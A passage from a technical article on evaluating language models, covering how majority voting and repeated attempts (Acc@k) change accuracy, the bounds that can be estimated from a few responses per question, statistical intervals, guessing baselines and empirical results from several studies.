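| --- | --- | --- |
| AIME (competition maths) | 9.6% | 19.3% |
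| MATH-500 | 29.7% | 48.7% |
| GPQA-Diamond (science, four options) | 60.9% | 74.4% |

On AIME, two wrong responses usually give different answers, even with reasoning on. Wrong responses match more often on GPQA-Diamond, partly because it is multiple choice, and two random picks from three wrong options would match a third of the time.

Reasoning raised the figure in all ten comparisons, which covered five benchmarks and two model sizes. The model gets fewer questions wrong with reasoning on, so the averages cover different questions, which could explain the increase. Althoubi therefore repeated the comparison using only questions that both modes got wrong at least twice. One of the ten comparisons had too few such questions, but reasoning raised the figure in the other nine.

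### Why a small voting gain implies much less

Take questions with two possible answers, so that the plurality vote and the strict majority agree. A vote over three responses is right with probability 3q² − 2q³. Subtracting q gives

Three-vote gain = E[q(1 − q)(2q − 1)]

This is the two-attempt gain multiplied by 2q − 1, which is positive when q is above 0.5 and negative when it is below. Voting therefore improves accuracy on questions the model usually gets right and lowers it on questions it usually gets wrong. The any-attempt gain has no negative terms, so it can be small only if nearly every question contributes little. A voting gain can also be small because large positive and negative terms cancel.

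Suppose a model has q = 0.6 on half the questions and q = 0.4 on the other half, for an Acc@1 of 50%. Majority voting over three responses raises accuracy to 64.8% on the first half and lowers it to 35.2% on the second, so overall accuracy stays at 50%, while Acc@3 is 86%. Voting adds nothing here even though the model is nearly as unstable as possible, with two responses to the same question differing in correctness 48% of the time, compared with a maximum of 50%.

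Liu (2026) proves in *When Can Voting Help, Hurt, or Change Course?* that equal numbers of questions at q and 1 − q cancel for every number of votes, so more votes wouldn't help. Two models can therefore have identical voting curves but very different distributions of q.

Liu also constructs five distributions that all have an Acc@1 of 75%. The table gives the scores that follow from them.

| Distribution of q | Vote of 3 | Vote of 5 | Limit of many votes | Acc@5 |
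| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 on 25% of questions, 1 on 75% | 75.0% | 75.0% | 75.0% | 75.0% |
| 0.25 on 33%, 1 on 67% | 71.9% | 70.1% | 66.7% | 92.1% |
| 0.2 on 21%, 0.6 on 21%, 1 on 58% | 74.0% | 73.8% | 79.2% | 93.0% |
| 0.4 on 30%, 0.9 on 70% | 78.6% | 78.9% | 70.0% | 97.7% |
| 0.51 on 51%, 1 on 49% | 75.3% | 75.4% | 100% | 98.6% |

The models in the first and last rows behave differently despite their similar five-vote scores of 75.0% and 75.4%. On half of the questions, each attempt by the last model has close to a 50% chance of being correct, and four extra attempts raise its any-attempt score by almost 24 points.

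In the third and fourth rows, the trend reverses after five votes because some questions settle sooner than others. Going from 2n + 1 votes to 2n + 3 changes the accuracy on one question by

C(2n+1, n+1) · [q(1 − q)]^(n+1) · (2q − 1)

The power of q(1 − q) shrinks quickly when q is far from 0.5 and slowly when q is close to 0.5. In the fourth row, the questions with q = 0.9 make nearly all their gains in the first five votes. The questions with q = 0.4 keep losing accuracy long after that, and the overall score eventually drops below its starting value.

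This also limits what an evaluator can learn from a fixed number of responses per question. Liu shows that J responses per question, on enough questions, determine the accuracy of any vote over up to J responses. For larger votes, two models can differ in accuracy even if their J responses give the same distribution of correct counts. Adding responses per question raises this limit, but adding questions does not.

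### What two responses per question can establish

In *Two Calls, Two Moments*, Liu asks how much an evaluator can say about voting from only two responses per question. The two responses give Acc@1, or μ, and the correlation between their correctness scores,

ρ = Var(q)/(μ(1 − μ))

ρ is the share of the variance that comes from differences between questions. It is 1 for model A and 0 for model B. It also corrects for the ceiling. Of the two models whose second attempt added 1.5 points, the one with 50% accuracy has a ρ of 0.94 and the one with 98% has a ρ of 0.23.

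Three-vote accuracy depends on the average of q³, which two responses do not reveal, so Liu works out the lowest and highest values it can take. Let D = μ(1 − μ)(1 − ρ), which is the two-attempt gain again. For a strict majority,

D[2μ(1 − ρ) − 1] ≤ three-vote gain ≤ D[2μ + 2ρ(1 − μ) − 1]

These bounds are the tightest possible, since some distribution of q reaches each end. For model B they coincide at 8.4 points. For the model with q at 0.6 and 0.4, ρ is 0.04 and the gain must lie within one point of zero. However, the same two numbers barely constrain accuracy with many votes, and in that example the limiting accuracy could be anywhere from 2% to 98%.

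A vote over three responses can raise or lower accuracy by at most D, which is half the rate at which two responses to the same question differ in correctness. A large gain from voting is therefore good evidence that the model is unstable, but a small gain is poor evidence that its answers are consistently right or wrong.

For models with an Acc@1 above 50%, the lower bound guarantees that three votes beat one when a second try after a wrong response succeeds more than half the time. This is equivalent to pairs with exactly one correct response being more than twice as common as pairs with both wrong. The worst case for voting is a model that always gets some questions right and has the same lower success rate, q, on all the others. A second try after a wrong response then succeeds at rate q, so voting helps in this case exactly when q is above 50%.

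Liu tested the method on two yes-or-no tasks. QQP asks whether two questions from the website Quora mean the same thing, and QNLI asks whether a sentence answers a question. Three small open models, Llama 3.1-8B, Phi-4-mini and Qwen2.5-7B, answered 8,192 examples from each task five times at each of three temperatures. The table shows four of the 18 combinations of task, model and temperature. The rate of differing pairs is calculated from μ and ρ.

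| Model, task and temperature | Acc@1 | ρ | Pairs that differ in correctness | Three-vote gain | Five-vote gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-7B, QNLI, 0.2 | 84.2% | 0.98 | 0.6% | +0.01 | −0.03 |
| Phi-4-mini, QQP, 2.0 | 71.0% | 0.70 | 12.3% | +0.12 | +0.32 |
| Phi-4-mini, QNLI, 2.0 | 80.2% | 0.52 | 15.2% | +1.34 | +1.98 |
| Llama 3.1-8B, QQP, 2.0 | 60.2% | 0.23 | 36.9% | +1.73 | +2.57 |

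The first two rows are a real example of the cancellation described above. Three votes added about a tenth of a point or less in both, but pairs of responses differed 20 times as often in the second. A second attempt would add 0.3 points to the any-attempt score in the first row and 6.2 points in the second. Someone who judged stability by the voting gain would conclude that the two were about equally stable.

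For Qwen, the two responses to each example were enough to show that voting was hardly worthwhile. Both were wrong on 1,272 examples, and exactly one was right on 51. After allowing for sampling error and the choice among 18 combinations, Liu calculated that three votes could add at most 0.46 points.

Two further experiments, each with 6,144 examples, tested the rule for a guaranteed gain. In one, Llama judged longer QQP pairs. In the other, Phi-4-mini answered QNLI questions whose wording changed at random with every response.

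| | Exactly one correct | Both wrong | Guaranteed three-vote gain, allowing for sampling error | Gain measured with a third response |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1-8B, longer QQP pairs | 37.6% | 15.7% | 0.70 points | 3.22 points |
| Phi-4-mini, QNLI with varied wording | 28.8% | 11.5% | 0.72 points | 4.65 points |

Liu measured the gains in the last column on 1,024 of the examples in each experiment. Both were well above the guaranteed minimum, as expected from a worst-case bound. The second experiment also shows why a large voting gain isn't a goal in itself. With three votes and varied wording, Phi-4-mini scored 81.2%, but a single response to one fixed, direct prompt scored 84.3% on the same examples.

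Voting can still help when the rule isn't met. Qwen3-14B's first two responses were both wrong on 32 of 496 grade-school maths problems from GSM8K, and exactly one was right on 23, far short of the required 64. The strict-majority score still rose from 91.9% with one response to 92.7% with nine, and a plurality vote with random tie-breaking reached 93.2%. The lower bound also applies to plurality votes, but the upper bound doesn't when a question has more than two possible answers.

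All of these results require independent responses. Liu removed that independence by using a cache that returned each fresh response three times in a row. The first two responses then always agreed, so the bounds narrowed to a single value, as they would for a perfectly stable model. The actual accuracy with more votes differed from that value by up to 0.78 points. In any of this section's calculations, caching can therefore make a model look more stable than it is.

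### The limit of many votes

As the number of votes grows, each answer's share of them approaches its probability, so the vote returns the model's most probable answer. Vote accuracy therefore approaches the share of questions on which that answer is correct. When a question has only two possible answers, the correct one wins if its probability q is above 0.5, but with more possible answers a much smaller q can be enough.

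Liu's paper on voting curves gives an example with three options, where the model picks the correct one with probability q = 0.4. If the other 60% of its answers all go to one wrong option, three-vote accuracy is 35.2% and falls toward zero as votes are added. If they are split evenly between the two wrong options, three-vote accuracy is 42.4% and rises toward 100%.

Li and Long (2026), in *Anytime-Valid PAC-Bayes Certificates for Adaptive Test-Time Scaling*, bound how fast the vote approaches its limit. Let p₁ be the probability of the correct answer, p₂ the probability of the runner-up, and m the number of possible answers. If the correct answer leads, then with k votes

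P(vote is wrong) ≤ (m − 1)e^(−sk), where s = −ln(1 − (√p₁ − √p₂)²)

If the most probable answer is wrong, the same kind of bound applies to the chance that the vote is right. The bound shrinks as votes are added, at a rate set by the gap between the probabilities of the wrong answer and the correct one. Extra votes therefore make the leading answer more certain to win, whether it is right or wrong.

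The bound falls below 1% at 226 votes for two answers with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, and at 917 votes for probabilities of 0.55 and 0.45. Halving the lead roughly quadruples the number of votes needed. Using a rougher calculation, Lewkowycz and colleagues reached a similar rule that identifying the leading answer takes about 4/(p₁ − p₂)² votes, which is 64 for a lead of 0.25 and 400 for a lead of 0.1.

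The vote settles sooner when the lead is larger, and also when errors are scattered across different wrong answers. With the same lead of 0.15, s is about four times as large when the top two answers have probabilities of 0.20 and 0.05 as when they have 0.55 and 0.40.

Acc@k counts a problem as solved if any response is correct, however rare correct responses are, so it doesn't depend on which answer is most common. On MATH-500, Li and Long collected nine responses per problem from GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model. The correct answer had the most votes on 70.6% of the problems and tied for the lead on another 1.0%. On 6.6%, it appeared at least once but lost to a more common wrong answer, and on the remaining 21.8% it never appeared. Voting over more responses would be unlikely to recover many of the 6.6%, except where the correct answer is the model's most probable answer and trailed only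 by chance.

The gap between Acc@k and majority voting grows with the number of responses. Lewkowycz and colleagues trained Minerva, a family of maths models. Voting reached 97% of its large-k accuracy with 64 samples on the MATH benchmark and 16 on GSM8K, while Acc@k kept rising. With 256 samples on MATH, the 62-billion-parameter model scored 43.4% by voting and 84.5% on Acc@k. Some of the rare correct answers came from faulty reasoning, and excluding those lowered the researchers' estimate of Acc@256 to above 68%.

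## How can a real gain be told from noise or guessing?

The formulas in the last section connect a gain to the distribution of q, but an evaluator has a limited number of questions and a few responses to each. A gain of 2 points could come from the choice of questions or from a few lucky responses.

### Questions are the independent units

Suppose a benchmark has 200 questions with ten responses each. These are not 2,000 independent observations, because the ten responses to a question all share its q. With N questions and n responses to each, the variance of the estimated Acc@1 is

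[Var(q) + E[q(1 − q)]/n]/N

Suppose a model has an Acc@1 of 70% on 200 questions and a ρ of 0.8, meaning that 80% of the variance in a single score comes from differences between questions. The standard error, the typical distance between the estimate and the true value, is 3.2 points with one response per question and 2.9 points with ten. Treating all 2,000 responses as independent would give 1.0 point, which is far too low.

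*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) set out statistical methods for language-model tests that later work builds on. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) divides the variance into data noise, which comes from the choice of questions, and prediction noise, which comes from differences among a model's responses to the same question. Data noise doesn't matter if the evaluator cares only about the questions on the test, as with a driving exam whose questions are public. In most evaluations, however, the questions represent a larger set, so data noise does matter, and collecting more responses to the same questions cannot reduce it.

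Sometimes the independent unit is larger than a question. *Same Scores, Different Decisions* asks 17 questions about each contract in its main test, so it treats each contract as one unit when calculating uncertainty.

### Comparing a vote with a single response

Suppose a model answers 200 questions once, and then a vote over several responses answers the same questions.

| | Vote right | Vote wrong |
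| --- | --- | --- |
| Single response right | 136 | 4 |
| Single response wrong | 8 | 52 |

Accuracy rises from 70% to 72%. Voting fixes eight questions and breaks four, and the other 188 contribute nothing to the gain. With f = 8/200 for the share fixed and b = 4/200 for the share broken,

Gain = f − b = 2 points

Standard error = √[(f + b − (f − b)²)/N] = 1.73 points

The 95% interval is the gain plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, or about −1.4 to +5.4 points. Voting could therefore be slightly harmful or quite useful.

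This is a paired comparison, because it subtracts the two scores question by question. Treating them as scores from two separate sets of 200 questions would give an interval of −6.9 to +10.9 points. Checking whether the two scores' own intervals overlap is also misleading. If voting corrected 16 wrong answers and changed no right answers to wrong ones, raising the score from 70% to 78%, the intervals would still overlap, even though a result this one-sided would almost never happen by chance.

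The sign test can also check the 8–4 split. If voting made no difference overall, each of the 12 changes would be equally likely to go either way, and a split at least this uneven would occur 39% of the time. A split at least as uneven as 10–2 would occur 3.9% of the time. If voting really corrects the answer on 4% of questions and makes it wrong on 2%, an evaluator needs about 1,170 questions for an 80% chance of getting an interval that excludes zero.

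Comparing the vote with the average score of all the stored responses, instead of with one response, gives a more precise estimate without any new questions. Suppose the vote uses five stored responses, and the model gives mixed results on only 30 of the 200 questions. On 20 of them, three responses are right and the vote is right. On the other ten, two responses are right but the three wrong ones agree, so the vote is wrong. Compared with one randomly chosen response, the vote fixes eight questions and breaks four on average, as before. Compared with the five-response average, it gains 0.4 on each of the 20 questions and loses 0.4 on each of the ten. The gain is still 2 points, but the interval narrows to between −0.1 and +4.1.

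Wang estimates how much pairing and averaging help when comparing two typical models on HumanEval, the set of 164 programming problems that Chen and colleagues introduced. The smallest difference that an unpaired comparison of single responses can detect is about 11 points. Pairing lowers this to 8 points, and pairing with averaging lowers it to between 2 and 4.

### The question-level bootstrap

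The bootstrap gives an interval for any of these scores without a special formula:

1. Draw 200 questions at random from the original 200, with replacement, so that some appear more than once and others not at all.
2. Keep all the responses to each question together, and recompute both scores and the gain.
3. Repeat this thousands of times. The middle 95% of the gains is the interval.

Both scores use the same questions in every round, so the comparison stays paired. Wang shows that the bootstrap, the sign test and the direct formula agree when enough questions change. The evaluator should not also redraw responses within each question, because duplicates would lower Acc@k, as the c/n shortcut does.

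The any-attempt gain cannot be negative, and one question with both a right and a wrong response proves that it is above zero. Checking whether the interval excludes zero therefore adds nothing, and the interval is useful only for judging the size of the gain.

### More questions or more responses?

If a response to a new question costs the same as another response to an old one, adding the new question is always better because it reduces both kinds of noise. However, estimating Acc@5 or a five-response vote requires at least five responses per question. A sensible plan is to collect that minimum for each question and spend the rest of the budget on more questions.

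The answer changes when each question has its own cost, such as writing it and checking the answer. Let σ_Q² be the variance between questions and σ_R² the variance between responses, both for the quantity the evaluator wants to measure. If a question costs c_Q to prepare and each response costs c_R, the best number of responses per question is about

n = √[(σ_R²/σ_Q²) × (c_Q/c_R)]

With equal variances and a preparation cost equal to nine responses, this gives three responses per question.

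In *Agentic RAG Evaluation*, Ning, Li and Kong (2026) tested three ways of using about 34 million tokens. They compared two methods of planning searches for a system that retrieves documents and answers from them. They scored the answers with F1, which measures word overlap with the reference answer.

| Questions | Search runs per question | Answers per search run | Standard error (F1 points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
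| 446 | 2 | 1 | 1.03 |
| 298 | 3 | 1 | 1.18 |
| 174 | 2 | 5 | 1.54 |

Using more questions cut the standard error by a third compared with taking five answers per search run. It also required more than twice as many searches, so the study's results don't show which plan was better value for money. Setting the temperature to 0 cut disagreement between repeated answers from 14.3% to 3.4% but did not make the comparison more precise. The standard error was 2.38 points, against 2.36 at temperature 0.7.

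Wang finds that prediction noise usually exceeds data noise in paired comparisons between models. On MATH-500, the standard error from data noise was typically less than half that from prediction noise. Sampling extra responses is therefore useful when no more questions can be added to the benchmark.

*Position* (2025), a paper on the theory of AI evaluation, suggests giving each question a small first round of responses, then further responses in proportion to the standard deviation of its results. For right-or-wrong scores that is √(q(1 − q)), where q is the chance of a correct response, so a question with q = 0.5 gets about five times as many further responses as one with q = 0.99. This is efficient for estimating Acc@1 but risky for Acc@k. A question with only wrong responses in the first round has an estimated standard deviation of zero and gets no more attempts, so the procedure can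 miss the rare successes that matter at large k.

### Voting on legal documents

*Same Scores, Different Decisions* reports voting gains too small to distinguish from noise. Each model read a contract and decided whether a statement followed from it, contradicted it or was not mentioned. For 30 contracts with one statement each, the researchers collected 12 responses to an identical request and 12 more across four versions of the request. They averaged the results of all eligible three-response votes. The table shows the gains over a single response in percentage points, with 95% intervals from resampling whole contracts.

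| Model | Identical requests | Varied requests |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Jev-1.13.0 | −0.40 (−1.21 to 0.00) | +0.83 (0.00 to +2.50) |
| Gemini-3.5-Flash | 0.00 (0.00 to 0.00) | +1.11 (−0.56 to +3.33) |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | +0.09 (−1.38 to +1.47) | +0.19 (−1.76 to +2.22) |
| Claude-Sonnet-5 | +0.41 (0.00 to +1.23) | +0.59 (−1.98 to +3.09) |

All eight intervals include zero. With identical requests, majority voting corrected 2.04% of Terra's decisions and turned another 1.95% from right to wrong, so the net gain of 0.09 percentage points came from two larger effects that nearly cancelled.

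With only 30 contracts, some of these intervals are less informative than they look. In the three cases where exactly one end of the interval is zero, voting changed the expected accuracy on just one contract. A bootstrap sample leaves out that contract 36% of the time and then shows no gain, so the interval must extend to zero. Gemini gave the same answer all 12 times for each contract, which produced an interval of zero width. But even if answers varied on 9.5% of similar contracts, a sample of 30 would include none of them 5% of the time.

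Another test used the other 93 contracts in the dataset, with votes only across different versions of the request. Accuracy changed by −1.02 points for Jev, +0.36 for Gemini, −0.65 for Terra and −0.63 for Sonnet, and every interval again included zero. The upper ends of the intervals for Jev, Terra and Sonnet were at most +0.63 points. This is better evidence that voting adds little than the results from the original 30 contracts, but it applies only to this task and these request formats.

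### Rankings from a single run

Small differences also affect which model appears to be best. In *Do Repetitions Matter?*, Alvarado Gonzalez, Bruno Hernandez and colleagues (2025) ran eight models three times on 105 maths problems in English and Spanish, each with and without a request for step-by-step reasoning. In 10 of 12 cases, a single run ranked at least one pair of models in a different order from the three-run result. Using two runs removed about 83% of these reversals.

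A reversal between two nearly equal models counts as much as one between very different models, so 10 out of 12 doesn't mean that most of each ranking was wrong. When the researchers tested whether models differed significantly from a baseline, using three runs instead of one changed none of the conclusions. The three-run result is also only a better estimate of the true ranking.

Repeating the runs three times reduced the reported standard error only from 2.88 to 2.73 points, or about 5%. According to the paper, this error shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of runs, but that would mean a 42% reduction for three runs. The ranking result doesn't depend on this figure.

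Counting repeated responses as independent can also make a result look more precise than it is. In this study, Grok-4 had the highest aggregate accuracy of the eight models, at 79.7%, with a reported interval of 74.9% to 83.8%. The width of that interval matches a calculation with 315 independent observations, but the model answered the same 105 problems three times. The paper reports a run-to-run correlation of at least 0.77 for most of Grok-4's settings. With that correlation, the margin of error would be about 7 points instead of 4.5.

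### A Bayesian alternative

Hariri, Samandar and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Pass@k*, propose replacing Acc@k and plain averages with a Bayesian estimate. Before seeing any responses, the method treats every value of q between 0 and 1 as equally likely. After c correct responses out of n, its estimate for the question is

(c + 1)/(n + 2)

For a question with no correct responses out of eight, the method estimates a score of 10% instead of 0%. It averages these estimates over questions and calculates a credible interval, a range that contains the true score with a stated probability under the method's assumptions. It can also use earlier results as a starting point and give partial credit.

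The method ranks models exactly as average accuracy does if it starts from equal likelihoods and every model has the same number of responses. Its practical advantage is that its interval doesn't shrink to zero width when every response is right or every response is wrong. In a simulation with 30 questions, Hariri and colleagues compared two artificial models with true accuracies of 60.8% and 62.1%. The better model came out ahead 83.7% of the time with 80 responses per question, and about 95% of the time with 199.

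With the Bayesian score, rankings of 11 real models settled after an average of 44 responses per question on one set of competition maths problems and 27 on another. With the best Acc@k scores, they took about 70 and 49. But the reference ranking used average accuracy over 80 responses, which favours a score that measures average accuracy. Acc@k measures something else, so it may rank models differently.

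The intervals treat the questions as fixed, so they show which model is better on those questions, not on similar ones. With enough responses, they become very narrow even for 30 questions. The formula for comparing two models also assumes that their responses are independent, so it doesn't apply to a vote and an average calculated from the same responses. Those need a paired comparison.

Using the same starting assumption to estimate the any-attempt gain would be a mistake, because it puts considerable weight on middle values of q, and an evaluator testing for stability needs to learn from the data how common those values are. Model A from the last section is always right on 70% of questions and always wrong on the rest, so its observed gain with five responses per question is zero. Treating every q as equally likely beforehand would produce an estimated gain of about 19 points.

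### Gains from guessing

On a question with four options, a random guess is right 25% of the time, but at least one of five guesses is right with probability 1 − 0.75^5, or 76%. Acc@5 is therefore 51 points higher than Acc@1, close to the maximum gain possible with five attempts. Majority voting stays at 25%, because every option is equally likely to win. The guesser's Acc@5 is higher than model A's, which stays at 70%.

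Most models combine some knowledge with some guessing. If a model answers 60% of four-option questions correctly every time and guesses uniformly on the rest, its Acc@1 is 70% and its Acc@5 is 90.5%, and the 20.5-point gain comes entirely from guessing.

Yona, Honovich and colleagues (2025), in *Keep Guessing?*, extend this idea to questions without listed options. Their baseline ignores the question and tries the k most common answers in the benchmark's training data. If G is the baseline's score after k guesses, the corrected score is

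(Acc@k − G)/(1 − G)

For the model that knows 60% of the answers, this correction gives 60% with either one or five attempts, so the apparent gain disappears. But the correction doesn't measure knowledge in general. Model A would score −26% at five attempts only because its extra attempts never succeed where the first one failed.

On 128 problems from the MATH benchmark, 1,000 attempts by Llama-3-70B solved 97%. Trying 1,000 common answers without reading the questions solved 73%, and combining ten model responses with 990 common answers solved 91%. Yona and colleagues concluded that models either know an answer or can do little better than informed guessing. But the six-point gap between 91% and 97% shows that the later samples still had some value for this model.

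All the models in the older Pythia family did worse than the list of common answers. In an earlier study by Brown and colleagues, Pythia-160M solved 0.27% of the problems with one attempt and 57% with 10,000, which had looked like impressive evidence of hidden ability in a very small model. Yona and colleagues examined ten correct answers from the much larger Pythia-12B and found faulty reasoning behind nine of them. On some factual questions with few plausible answers, the list also beat stronger models when k was large.

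The list has an advantage because it never repeats a guess, while a model often does. If a model scores below the list, its any-attempt gain alone is poor evidence of reasoning ability, though some of its correct responses may not have been guesses.

### Choosing the best result afterwards

An evaluator who tries several values of k, prompts or voting rules and reports the best one tends to overstate the gain. In the 200-question example, the standard error was 1.73 points. If ten voting methods had no real effect and their errors were independent, the best would show a gain of about 2.7 points on average. Methods tested on the same questions usually have related errors, which makes the overstatement smaller but doesn't remove it.

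Cakiroglu, Dalkilic and Kurban (2026), in *Oracle Gaps in Reliability Coverage*, measured this bias in choosing between models. They trained five copies of a model that differed only in their random seed, and collected 16 responses from each copy to each of 240 geometry problems. A problem counted as covered if the estimated success rate was at least 10%, which required at least two correct responses out of 16. Choosing the copy with the highest estimate for each problem covered 11.3 percentage points more of the problems than the best single copy did.

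To see how much of this came from luck, they pooled the 80 outcomes for each problem and split them at random into five groups of 16. This removed any real difference between the copies, but the gap still averaged 0.096. When they chose a copy using half of its responses and scored it on the other half, the gap fell to 0.020.

The random redistribution doesn't prove that the copies were identical. In simulations with a true gap of about 0.05, the test detected it only half the time, and collecting 64 responses instead of 16 raised this to 90%. The method also found real differences when the researchers trained two copies more heavily on different datasets, with a gap of 0.054 compared with 0.032 after random redistribution.

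The bias in this study comes from using the same noisy estimates to choose a model and to score it. Acc@k also depends on the best of several responses, but it is meant to measure that, and its standard estimator is unbiased. To avoid a similar bias with a voting method, researchers can choose the settings on one set of questions and measure the gain on another.

### What repeated failure rules out

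If a model fails a question n times in a row, its q could still be well above zero. The 95% upper limit is the value at which n failures would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − q)^n = 0.05, so q = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Failures in a row | Upper limit on q |
| --- | --- |
| 5 | 45% |
| 8 | 31% |
| 64 | 4.6% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |

After eight failures, q, the chance that a single attempt succeeds, could still be as high as 31%. Five more attempts would then have an 85% chance of solving the question. Even after 1,000 failures, q could be 0.3%, which would give another 1,000 attempts a 95% chance of at least one success.

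These limits apply to a question chosen in advance, not to one chosen because the model failed it. If 100 questions all have q = 0.1, the model will fail all eight attempts on about 43 of them. An evaluator who labels those questions impossible for the model would be wrong, since each still has a 10% chance of a correct answer on any attempt.

### Small gains, undetected gains and worthwhile gains

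A gain may be large even if its interval includes zero. In the 200-question example, the true gain could be more than 5 points. To show that a gain is small, an evaluator should decide beforehand what size would matter, say one point, and check that the whole interval lies below it. If voting fixes 3% of questions and breaks 3%, an interval of ±1 point requires about 2,300 questions. For Qwen2.5-7B, Liu's limit of 0.46 points did show that voting could add little.

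A clear gain can also be too small to matter in practice. Wang gives the example of two models with accuracies of 60% and 61% on every question. With enough responses, the difference between them can always be detected.

The value of voting depends on its cost. In the legal study, a three-response vote cost exactly three times as much as a single response. For Claude-Sonnet-5 with identical requests, that added 2.2 cents per decision. If the estimated gain of 0.41 points were real, each additional correct decision would cost about $5. That could be worth paying for an important contract but not for a routine search. However, the interval around the estimate includes zero, so there may be no gain.

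The money could also go towards a different method or model. *Sample More, Reflect Less* (2026) compares methods at equal token cost, pairs the results by question and corrects for testing several methods at once. In its tests, repeated sampling beat two methods in which a model criticises and revises its own work. In the legal study's main test, switching from Jev to Gemini-3.5-Flash cost about six times as much and raised accuracy by 5.16 points, with an interval of 3.49 to 6.98. Voting with Jev tripled the cost and produced no detectable gain.

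## When have extra attempts helped, and when has voting failed?

Competition mathematics has produced some of the largest recent gains from extra attempts. *Funnel of Thoughts* (Park, Han and colleagues, 2026) collected 32 responses per problem from each of six open reasoning models. The problems came from two years of the AIME, a hard US competition (30 problems each), from the easier AMC (40 problems) and from MATH-500. Averaged over the 24 pairs of model and problem set, Acc@1 was 76.8%, vote accuracy was 85.9% and Acc@32 was 91.3%. The any-attempt gain was 14.4 points, and the gain from voting was about 9 points.

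The table shows six of the 24 pairings.

| Model and problem set | Acc@1 | Vote of 32 | Acc@32 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, AIME 2024 | 29.2% | 56.7% | 80.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, AIME 2025 | 24.3% | 33.3% | 53.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, AIME 2024 | 54.9% | 80.0% | 83.3% |
| Qwen3-4B, AIME 2025 | 68.8% | 86.7% | 86.7% |
| Qwen3-30B, AIME 2024 | 86.8% | 93.3% | 93.3% |
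| Qwen3-30B, AMC 2023 | 99.7% | 100% | 100% |

The smallest model gained 51 points from extra attempts on AIME 2024, while Qwen3-30B gained 0.3 points on the AMC, which brought it to 100%. The share of this gain that majority voting captures also varies. On AIME 2025, voting with Qwen3-4B got as many problems right as at least one of 32 attempts did, but with the smallest model it captured less than a third of the gain. Each AIME set has 30 problems, so one problem is worth 3.3 points and individual results are noisy.

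The 14.4-point average gives AIME's 30 problems the same weight as MATH-500's 500. If every problem counts equally, Acc@1 is 90.5%, the any-attempt gain is 7.0 points and the voting gain is 3.9. On the two AIME sets alone, those gains rise to 22.4 and 14.3 points. The same responses can therefore show a large gain or a modest one, depending on how the evaluator averages the scores.

A large gain can also come from unfinished responses. Park and colleagues separately tested Phi-4-reasoning, a Microsoft model, on AIME 2024. Its Acc@1 was 15.7%, its vote accuracy 50.0% and its Acc@32 73.3%. But on average, 19 of the 32 responses to each problem contained no final answer. About 39% of the rest were right, so leaving the unfinished responses out of the vote, as with Vicuna-13B on Snarks, accounts for roughly two-thirds of the 34-point voting gain.

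An older result shows a much wider gap between voting and Acc@k. *HARP* (Yue, Madaan and colleagues, 2024) drew 64 responses per problem from Gemini 1.5 Pro, then one of Google's leading models, on short-answer problems from US competitions. Acc@k rose from 57.3% with one response to 85.7% with 64, but majority voting reached only 66.3%. Voting therefore achieved 9.0 of the 28.4 points gained, or about a third, compared with almost two-thirds for the newer reasoning models. The problems and the number of responses also differ, so the comparison doesn't show that reasoning made voting more effective. Within HARP, voting helped more on harder problems, except at the hardest level.

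### Votes that changed almost nothing

In *Large language models for post-publication peer review*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave eight language models the abstracts of biomedical articles. One task was to decide whether experts had recommended the article, and the other was to predict which of three ratings an expert had given a recommended article. They prompted each model in four ways, for 32 configurations per task, and ran each configuration ten times on 100 articles at temperature 0.

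A vote over the ten runs beat a single run in only six of the 32 configurations for the first task and eight of 32 for the second. The mean gain was below 0.3 points in both. Agreement between runs was generally high, with an average Fleiss' kappa of 0.885 for recommendations and 0.760 for ratings. Kappa is 1 when all runs agree and 0 when they agree only as often as expected by chance.

The averages hide some unstable configurations, however.

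| Model, prompt and task | Kappa | Single run | Vote of ten |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o-mini, no examples, recommendation | 0.98 | 70% | 70% |
| Llama 3.3-70B, no examples, rating | 1.00 | 31% | 31% |
| DeepSeek V3.1, no examples, rating | 0.26 | 38% | 38% |
| DeepSeek V3.1, six fixed examples, rating | 0.29 | 36% | 44% |

Llama gave the same ratings in all ten runs and did no better than random guessing, which would be right about a third of the time. DeepSeek's ratings changed often with both prompts, but majority voting helped only with the second. The configuration in the third row gained nothing from voting and is one of the least stable in the study. Its ratings also changed at temperature 0, which the researchers chose to minimise variation.

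The 8-point gain in the last row, equal to eight articles, was the largest in the rating task. Because it is the best of 32 results, it probably overstates how much voting would help on new articles. The largest gain for recommendations was 6 points, for GPT-5 with randomly chosen examples.

*SafeLawBench* reports results on far more questions, about 25,000 multiple-choice ones. It collected five answers to each from 20 models, at a temperature 0.1 above each model's default. Claude-3.5-Sonnet had an Acc@1 of 80.9% and an Acc@5 of 81.7%, so no way of choosing among its answers, including voting, could have added more than 0.8 points. GPT-4o had almost the same Acc@1, 80.5%, but a higher Acc@5, 87.6%, and its reported gain from voting was also only 0.8 points. Llama-3.1-70B had an Acc@1 of 74.3% and an Acc@5 of 87.9%, and gained 2.4 points from voting. Voting helped 18 of the 20 models, while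 Vicuna-13B, the least accurate, lost 0.6 points.

These voting gains may be too low. According to the same paper, GPT-4o answered 82.8% of the questions correctly at least three times out of five. A plurality vote on those answers must be at least 82.8% accurate, yet the paper reports 81.2%. Llama-3.1-70B has the same problem, since it got 78.8% of the questions right at least three times but has a reported vote accuracy of 76.6%. The two calculations must have used different answers or different scoring rules. Based on the three-out-of-five figures, the gains would be at least 2.3 points for GPT-4o and 4.5 for Llama, but still almost nothing for Claude.

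### Votes that lower accuracy on most questions

Majority voting can raise average accuracy while lowering accuracy on most questions. Bahuguna sampled 64 responses at temperature 0.7 to each of the 198 four-option science questions in GPQA Diamond, and compared the expected accuracy of a 64-response vote with that of a single response.

| | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3-8B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Single response | 34.2% | 27.3% |
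| Vote of 64 | 36.9% | 31.3% |
| Questions on which voting lowers accuracy | 56.6% | 65.7% |
| Largest loss on one question | 47 points | 46 points |
| Largest gain on one question | 66 points | 70 points |

Voting lowers accuracy on questions where the model's most probable answer is wrong, as the many-vote limit implies. Average accuracy still rises because the gains on other questions outweigh these losses.

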